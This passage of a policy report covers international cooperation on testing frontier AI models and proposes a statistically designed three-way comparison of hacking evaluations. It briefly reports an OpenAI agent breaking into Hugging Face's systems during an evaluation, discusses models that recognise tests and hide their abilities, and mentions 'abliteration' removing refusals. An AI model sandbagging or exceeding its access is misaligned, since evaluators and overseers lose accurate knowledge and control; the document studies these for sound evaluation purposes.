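The signatories also recognise the danger of people removing an open-weight model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing. A government relying on a published refusal score for such a model would need to know whether the evaluators had tried this. The score does not measure how altered copies behave, and anyone can make them, but a score for what the model can do without its safeguards would still be useful.

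### Britain and Canada

Governments that trust each other can exchange what the Paris repository will leave out. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They plan regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on compatible standards so that each can recognise the other's security practices.

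Sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This is quick because the secure channels and the rules for handling secrets already exist, but it excludes France, Germany and the EU's AI Office. If governments share alarming results mostly this way, two members of the Network could know very different things about the same model. The exemption in the Common Criteria arrangement similarly lets governments treat national security separately.

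The two countries promised less on joint testing. They are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges more than two years after they first announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024, and distrust is unlikely to be the reason.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no further official AI talks for about two years. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them.

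China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

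#### Whether testing is on the agenda

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the agreement did not mention this.

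Chinese commentary suggests different priorities. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. Yuyuan Tantian expected the November talks to cover how to classify and grade AI risks, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. It did not mention joint testing. It argued for starting with definitions, which is sensible because two governments that disagree about what counts as a serious loss of control will also disagree about which test results should worry them.

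It is unclear whether the November session took place, and therefore whether officials discussed testing. No date had been announced by 17 November, and a week later Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the session was still due that month.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief news summary from BigGo Finance, reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but doesn't explain what these are. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement is a commitment to test a model or share a result.

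#### The incident channel

Governments could still share test results through the incident channel. Tests can cause incidents, as when an OpenAI agent got into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Xiao notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. An institute might also discover during testing that a model already in use in both countries can do something unexpectedly dangerous, and it would then have good reason to warn the other side before publishing.

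But the governments have not said what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. A government that received a warning based on a test would want to know which version of the model the evaluators had used and whether it could repeat the result. Without the test items, it might suspect that the warning was an attempt to discredit a competitor's product.

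### Proposals for cooperation on testing

Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. It would try to bring the two countries closer on evaluation methods, what to expect of tests before release and how to classify risks. Experts would also need places to compare methods frankly, online or in a third country, without fearing that taking part could make it harder to travel later.

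American proposals are similarly modest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Abiri would go further, with talks on what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. None of these proposals would have either government accept the other's test results. That is probably realistic, because the two countries have not yet compared results in an organised way.

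#### Distrust and bureaucracy

Xiao considers the main obstacles "less technical than political". She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The United States imposed such a restriction in November, when its new chip rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. Xiao also criticises Beijing because it calls for substantive technical talks but has not published a clear agenda of its own, which has left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

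Some of the difficulty would remain even if the two governments trusted each other. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, while officials have the authority to make policy. She thinks both governments still need to build a lot of capacity. For example, CAISI is small, and CnAISDA leaves testing to its members.

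The talks have gone through trade officials. This is a convenient way to get AI onto the agenda, but the US–EU agreement of 1998 showed that trade negotiators can achieve little when the agencies that do the work are unwilling or too busy. If a Treasury official agrees to exchange testing methods, somebody at CAISI still has to decide which methods are safe to send, get permission to send them and find time to answer questions from the Chinese laboratory that receives them.

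Distrust is a good explanation for why neither side would hand over its weapons tests, but a less convincing one for why American and Chinese institutes have not published a joint comparison using a harmless public test and an open-weight model. That comparison would not require either side to reveal a secret, but each would need a few staff with the authority to do it.

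## A three-way comparison worked through

Governments and laboratories have found several ways of relying on foreign test results, and each solves part of the problem for AI.

| Precedent | Common object | Common method | Peer checks | Scope limits | Right to refuse | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key comparisons | Yes, the travelling standard | No, laboratories usually choose | Reviews of each laboratory's claims, sometimes with visits | Listed quantities, at a declared uncertainty | Regulators are not bound | Takes part |
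| US–EU agreement of 1998 | No | The importing side's rules | Challenges to listed bodies; audits for medicines | Six product sectors | Can suspend a testing body or recall a product | Not a party |
| OECD chemical data | No | Yes, the Test Guidelines | Government inspections of laboratories | Chemical safety studies | Must accept the data but not the conclusion | Had not joined in full by 2020 |
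| Common Criteria | No | Yes, with joint profiles for some products | Foreign experts follow a real certification | Usually up to level 2 | For uses involving classified information | Uses the standard but is not a member |
| The Network's joint tests | Yes, the same AI models | Partly | Shared logs in the 2024 pilot | Research only | No duty to accept anything | Not a member |

China has fully joined only one of these arrangements, the key comparisons. In none of the others do several laboratories routinely measure the same thing and publish each laboratory's result with its uncertainty. A three-way AI comparison could therefore start from rules that Chinese, American and European metrologists already follow. It would also need a common method, as the OECD's chemical tests do, because most AI scores have no meaning apart from the procedure that produced them.

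### The design

Hacking is a good subject for the first comparison because the three sides describe the danger in similar terms and the test server shows whether an attack worked. The institutes would test three open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 from China, gpt-oss from the United States and one from the French company Mistral AI. If they tested only one model, the institute from its home country might get a higher score just because its staff had more practice with it.

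#### A fixed procedure

All three institutes would use the same prompts, agent software, number of attempts and computing budget. In thermometry, laboratories that compare their freezing points of indium also all use the same kind of equipment, according to the *Guide to the Analysis of CCT Key Comparison Results* (2026), which the CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons wrote for the CIPM's committee on temperature. The reference value is then the best estimate of what the prescribed procedure gives. An AI reference value would likewise estimate how often a model succeeds under the agreed procedure, not the most a skilled attacker could get it to do.

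Institutes that want to know the most a model can do could also run an open-ended search and report the results separately. They shouldn't average those results, because if one team gets a model to break into a server, the model can do it, no matter how many other teams fail.

The protocol has to define even simple terms. CAISI, for example, sets budgets in weighted tokens. It counts output tokens in full, distinct input tokens at 23%, and all input, including text the agent rereads, at 2%. An attempt with 500,000 output tokens, 1 million distinct input tokens and 10 million input tokens in total would use 930,000 weighted tokens. An institute that counted distinct input in full would count the same attempt as 1.7 million and, with a limit of 1 million, would stop it early.

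#### Hidden tasks

Each institute would write 40 new tasks, and the three would exchange them shortly before the test. The combined 120 tasks should be enough for a useful result. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

The tasks should use flaws that software makers have already fixed, so that a leak would spoil the test but not give attackers new flaws to exploit. Each institute would run the models on its own computers to keep the tasks hidden from the developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a testing programme NIST announced in July 2026 also uses datasets that developers can't see, and that outside researchers can contribute some of them.

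An institute might do better on the tasks it wrote, because it knows how to solve them. The institutes could check for this by recalculating each institute's result without the 40 tasks it contributed.

#### Sealed submissions

In a key comparison, the pilot laboratory sees every result first. Rival governments might not agree on who should have that role, but they could use hashes instead. Each institute would put its scores, uncertainty budget and full logs in a file and publish the file's hash by a deadline. The institutes would release their files only after all three hashes were public. If an institute changed its file after seeing the others' results, the file would no longer match its published hash.

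One drawback is that nobody could query an odd result while the files were sealed. The guidelines of CCPR (2019), the CIPM's committee for measurements of light, have the pilot begin a separate check of the reported results before it writes the first draft. The AI institutes would instead have to check their own files for mistakes before the deadline.

They should also agree on the formula for the reference value in advance, because rival governments would otherwise have an obvious reason to argue for whichever formula suited them. The temperature group disagrees with choosing the formula beforehand for its own comparisons, because the right statistical method depends on the data. The institutes could agree to use the weighted mean if the results pass the consistency test. If the results fail for a reason nobody can fix, they could use the median, which Bich and colleagues offer as a fallback.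 The median suits cases where up to about a third of the results are discrepant, so with three institutes it can cope with one bad result but not two.

### An invented example

Suppose institutes A, B and C run the 120 tasks on one of the models and report success rates of 62%, 58% and 49%, with standard uncertainties of 2, 2 and 2.5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and the letters do not stand for particular countries.

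The weights are 1/2² = 0.25 for A and B, and 1/2.5² = 0.16 for C. With the formulas for key comparisons, the reference value and its standard uncertainty are

x_ref = (0.25 × 62 + 0.25 × 58 + 0.16 × 49) / 0.66 = 57.3

u(x_ref) = 1/√0.66 = 1.23

The consistency test gives

χ² = 4.67²/2² + 0.67²/2² + 8.33²/2.5² = 16.7

The limit for three institutes is 5.99, so the results disagree by much more than their uncertainties can explain. C's deviation is 49 − 57.3 = −8.3 points, and its 95% uncertainty is 2√(2.5² − 1.23²) = 4.4 points.

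C checks its logs and finds that its software counted distinct input tokens in full instead of at 23%. This made the token limit too low, and many long attempts ended early. C corrects the count, runs the tasks again and gets 56%. The reference value rises to 59.0 and χ² falls to 3.9, below its limit.

| Institute | First score | First deviation | Score after C's rerun | New deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
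| A | 62 | +4.7 ± 3.2 | 62 | +3.0 ± 3.2 |
| B | 58 | +0.7 ± 3.2 | 58 | −1.0 ± 3.2 |
| C | 49 | −8.3 ± 4.4 | 56 | −3.0 ± 4.4 |

All three institutes' scores now agree with the reference value. In the first round, A's score had seemed wrong too, because C's low score had pulled the mean down. Without C, the first reference value would have been 60, A's deviation would have been +2.0 ± 2.8, and C's would have been −11.0 ± 5.7. But the institutes couldn't have dropped C's score just because it was far from the others. The CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons requires a documented, substantive reason for leaving out a result, and the institutes had none until C found its mistake.

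If C had found nothing wrong, the institutes would have used the median as the reference value. It would have been close to 58, with C about 9 points below it. The published report would have shown an unexplained disagreement, which would still be useful to a government deciding whether to rely on C.

#### Handling the rerun

C already knew its first score was too low when it reran the tasks, so the new agreement is weaker evidence than a match at the first attempt would have been. The first score should stand, as it would under BIPM rules, and the institutes should publish the rerun beside it.

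The logs can show whether C's explanation is plausible. A rise of 7 points on 120 tasks means about eight more tasks solved. If the token limit caused the low score, most of the new successes should be on tasks where the limit had cut off earlier attempts. The three institutes could also run a fresh set of hidden tasks, which would be more convincing but more expensive.

Institutes that pass the test can still get different scores. A and C are 6 points apart, and the 95% uncertainty of that difference is 6.4 points, so a real bias of 3 or 4 points at one of them could easily go unnoticed.

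### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

A's uncertainty of 2 points might include 0.9 points for random variation over ten attempts at each task and 1.8 points for possible errors in its set-up, since √(0.9² + 1.8²) ≈ 2. It includes nothing for the choice of tasks, because A, B and C all used the same 120. If those tasks happened to be easy, all three scores would be too high by a similar amount, and the differences between them would hardly change.

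Including this uncertainty would have hidden C's mistake. Suppose the model's chance of success has a standard deviation of 38 points across tasks. The choice of 120 tasks then adds a standard uncertainty of 38/√120, or about 3.5 points. If each institute had added this to its own uncertainty as though it were independent, χ² for the first round would have been about 5.0 instead of 16.7. The results would have passed, and C would have had no reason to check its token limit.

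The choice of tasks does matter when someone uses the result to describe the model's general hacking ability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the paper, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

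In the invented example, the model's accuracy on the benchmark is 59%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±2.5 points. For hacking tasks of this kind in general, the margin is about ±7 points. The institutes should use the narrower margin when comparing their results with one another and the wider one when telling a government what the model can do.

### Linking different tests

Governments might refuse to share some of their tasks, especially those based on their own networks. They could still compare results if their tests had some tasks in common. Test designers call these shared tasks anchor items, and schools use them to compare exams from different years.

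#### How anchors work

Item response theory, which CAISI used to rank DeepSeek V4 Pro, turns the results on anchor items into a common scale. A widely used version adds a number, a, to CAISI's formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is again the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The new number, discrimination, describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI's version in effect sets it to 1 for every task.

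The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so two institutes that fit the formula separately will get numbers they can't compare directly.

Suppose A and C each have a test of 100 tasks, 20 of which are the same, and both set a to 1. The shared tasks have an average difficulty of 0.3 on A's scale and 0.8 on C's. C's numbers are therefore 0.5 too high for A's scale, so a model with an ability of 1.2 on C's scale has an ability of 0.7 on A's. It should solve a task of difficulty 0 on A's scale about 67% of the time. Without the correction, A would have predicted 77%.

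The link between the two scales is also uncertain. If the difference between them varies from one anchor to another with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over 20 anchors has a standard error of 0.6/√20, or 0.13. For a task the model solves half the time, an error of that size shifts the estimated success rate by about 3 percentage points. More anchors would reduce the error, but the institutes would have to reveal more tasks.

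Models can act as anchors too. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that this works especially well for AI, because a model can take every part of a large test, while few students could. A and C could keep all their tasks secret and link their tests through open-weight models that both had tested, but they would need many more models than the three travelling standards.

#### Tasks that favour one group

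An anchor is useful only if it is equally hard for models of equal ability in every group. When it isn't, it has what psychologists call differential item functioning. A hacking task might be easier for Chinese models because its instructions come from Chinese software manuals, or because a Chinese developer trained its models on similar tasks. If A tested mainly American models and C mainly Chinese ones, anchors like this would distort the link.

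To check for this, evaluators compare models of similar overall ability. Suppose 14 of 20 Chinese models solve a task, but only 9 of 20 American ones do. The difference in log-odds is 1.05, with a standard error of about 0.66, so it could be due to chance. With 50 models in each group, the same difference would be statistically significant. Running each model more times wouldn't help much, because the main limit is the number of models in each group. Few developers make models capable of difficult hacking tasks, so experts would also have to review the anchors by hand.

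Dhar, Peng and Søgaard looked for such effects in translated tests in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026). They ran 102 models on a maths test in 11 languages and 103 models on a general knowledge test in seven. For each language, they used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least, then checked whether the other items were easier or harder than in English.

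On average, 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the knowledge items had shifted significantly in difficulty. For Swahili, 69% of the knowledge items had. Among the items that shifted, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points. An institute that translated its anchors and assumed they were equally hard in both languages could therefore get a badly wrong link.

Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and neither test was about safety. Translation may affect hacking tasks less, since much of the work is in programming languages. Even so, the institutes should give all the models the same original instructions where they can, and check any translated anchors before using them.

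#### When one number is not enough

V4 Pro's uneven results in CAISI's tests suggested that one ability score per model is too simple. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a similar formula to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. But compared with its predictions, Claude models did better on a software test and worse on a test that involved images, while Gemini models did better on the image test. A link based mostly on one company's models could therefore be wrong for another's.

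The assumption is weaker still for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so if an institute combined both kinds of test into one "safety" score, a lower score on one would tend to offset a higher score on the other.

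Hacking tests are more likely to fit a single scale, and CAISI already fits a separate one for them. CAISI still has to choose how complex to make the formula. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that tasks on all eight benchmarks differed in discrimination, which is evidence against CAISI's simpler version. But Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty, which supports using the simpler version internationally. The institutes could fit both versions and see whether the link changes.

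The formula also assumes that once a model's ability is known, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that some AI benchmarks violate this assumption. In the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 faced, an agent had to complete one step before it could try the next. Counting the 32 steps as 32 separate tasks would make the score look far more precise than it is.

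Linking is therefore a second-best method. It can show whether two hacking tests give broadly similar results, but its errors would often be larger than the differences between institutes that a direct comparison could detect.

### How far to rely on a result

Exchanging reports is the least demanding form of cooperation. The recipient uses the other institute's result to decide whether to investigate, but doesn't rely on it. This requires no earlier comparison, only a clear description of the model, the tasks and the settings. The report is much more useful if it includes the result for each task, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends as standard practice. The recipient can then look for faulty tasks and recalculate the score without them.

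A recipient could go further and accept a raw score as if its own staff had measured it, while deciding for itself what the score means. It should do this only if the other institute's results have recently agreed with the reference value on the same kind of test, and it should still allow for some undetected bias. After the rerun, C's deviation was −3.0 ± 4.4, so C's scores might be as much as 7 points too low. If C then tests a new model alone and gets 50%, a cautious recipient would consider what it would do if the true figure were 57%.

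Accepting a judgement that a model has crossed a danger threshold requires the most trust. The governments first need to agree on the threshold. Song and colleagues suggest that even competitors might want to share carefully defined risk thresholds. But governments that share a threshold can still reach different verdicts. Suppose the threshold in the example is 60%. After the rerun, A's score of 62% is above it, while B's 58% and C's 56% are below it, even though all three results agree statistically.

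The institutes could avoid this by treating the threshold as crossed unless the whole 95% range is below it. The ranges are 58–66% for A, 54–62% for B and 51–61% for C, so all three would issue a warning. This rule would produce some false alarms, which an institute could reduce by measuring more precisely.

Governments should be more willing to accept warnings than reassurances. If C reports that a model broke into a test server, A can run the recorded commands on a fresh copy of the server to see whether they work. If C reports that the model failed, A has to trust that C tried hard enough to make it succeed. A government might therefore agree to act on a foreign warning long before it lets a foreign reassurance replace its own test.

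### Objections

#### Deliberate misreporting

A sealed file can contain a false result. The institutes could discourage this by opening the files, then choosing tasks at random and checking their logs. If an institute had faked successes on 12 of the 120 tasks, a random check of 30 tasks would have a 97% chance of including at least one fake. Replaying the recorded attack would then show that it didn't work.

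False failures are harder to detect, because a replay shows only that the recorded attempt failed. An institute might report them to make its own country's models look harmless. But the other two institutes would be testing the same models, and it would have to lower its score without knowing theirs. A large reduction would therefore show up as a deviation, though a small one might not.

Two institutes could also privately agree on their scores before sealing them, which would make the third look wrong. The third could defend itself by asking for a check of all three sets of logs.

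An institute could still report honestly in the comparison and dishonestly later, when it is the only one to have tested an important model. Good results in a comparison are therefore evidence of competence but only weak evidence of honesty, which is another reason to limit what governments accept without checking.

#### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test and hides its ability could mislead all three institutes in the same way. However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for unusual patterns of answers and caught at least 80% of the cases in which they had told models to hold back selectively.

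#### Closed models

Many of the most capable models are closed, and developers are unlikely to give their weights to three governments. The institutes could still compare their methods on open-weight models. The best of these, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are now good enough at hacking to make the comparison useful.

An institute that had done well could then test a closed model it had access to and send the others its results. The comparison would be evidence that the institute could run and grade the tasks, but it wouldn't support the institute's claim that the developer had switched off every filter, or prove that the developer had provided the right model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest comparing a service's answers with stored answers from the model it is supposed to provide. They checked this method on 16 services with 500 questions each. The method requires trustworthy stored answers,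 which a foreign institute might not have for an unreleased model.

A good result in the comparison would not oblige American developers to give a Chinese institute access to their models.

#### New releases

CCM, the CIPM's committee for mass, describes key comparisons as "usually multi-year efforts", and BIPM rules allow up to 18 months just for sending the standards between institutes. An AI comparison could be much quicker, because all the institutes can download the models on the same day. It would still take longer than the one-week assessment of Kimi K3, mainly because the institutes would have to write new tasks and agree on the protocol.

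By the time the comparison was finished, a developer might have replaced one of the models. The scores would then be out of date, but the evidence about the institutes would still be useful. A government that knew A and C had recently agreed on three models could give more weight to C's test of a fourth. That evidence would also go out of date, for example if C changed its agent software. A yearly comparison might be a reasonable start, with an extra one after any major change in method.

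The institutes could link each year's results to the next by retesting an old model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 on one scale by using models that have scores from several periods. Open-weight models suit this especially well because their files don't change. If an old model scored 59% one year and 65% the next on the same reserve tasks and settings, and chance couldn't explain the gap, something in the institute's set-up must have changed.

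Old tasks eventually become too easy. In item response theory, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving it. A task that a model solves 95% of the time gives only about a fifth as much information as one it solves half the time. The institutes would therefore have to add harder tasks every year while keeping enough of the old ones to link results from one year to the next.
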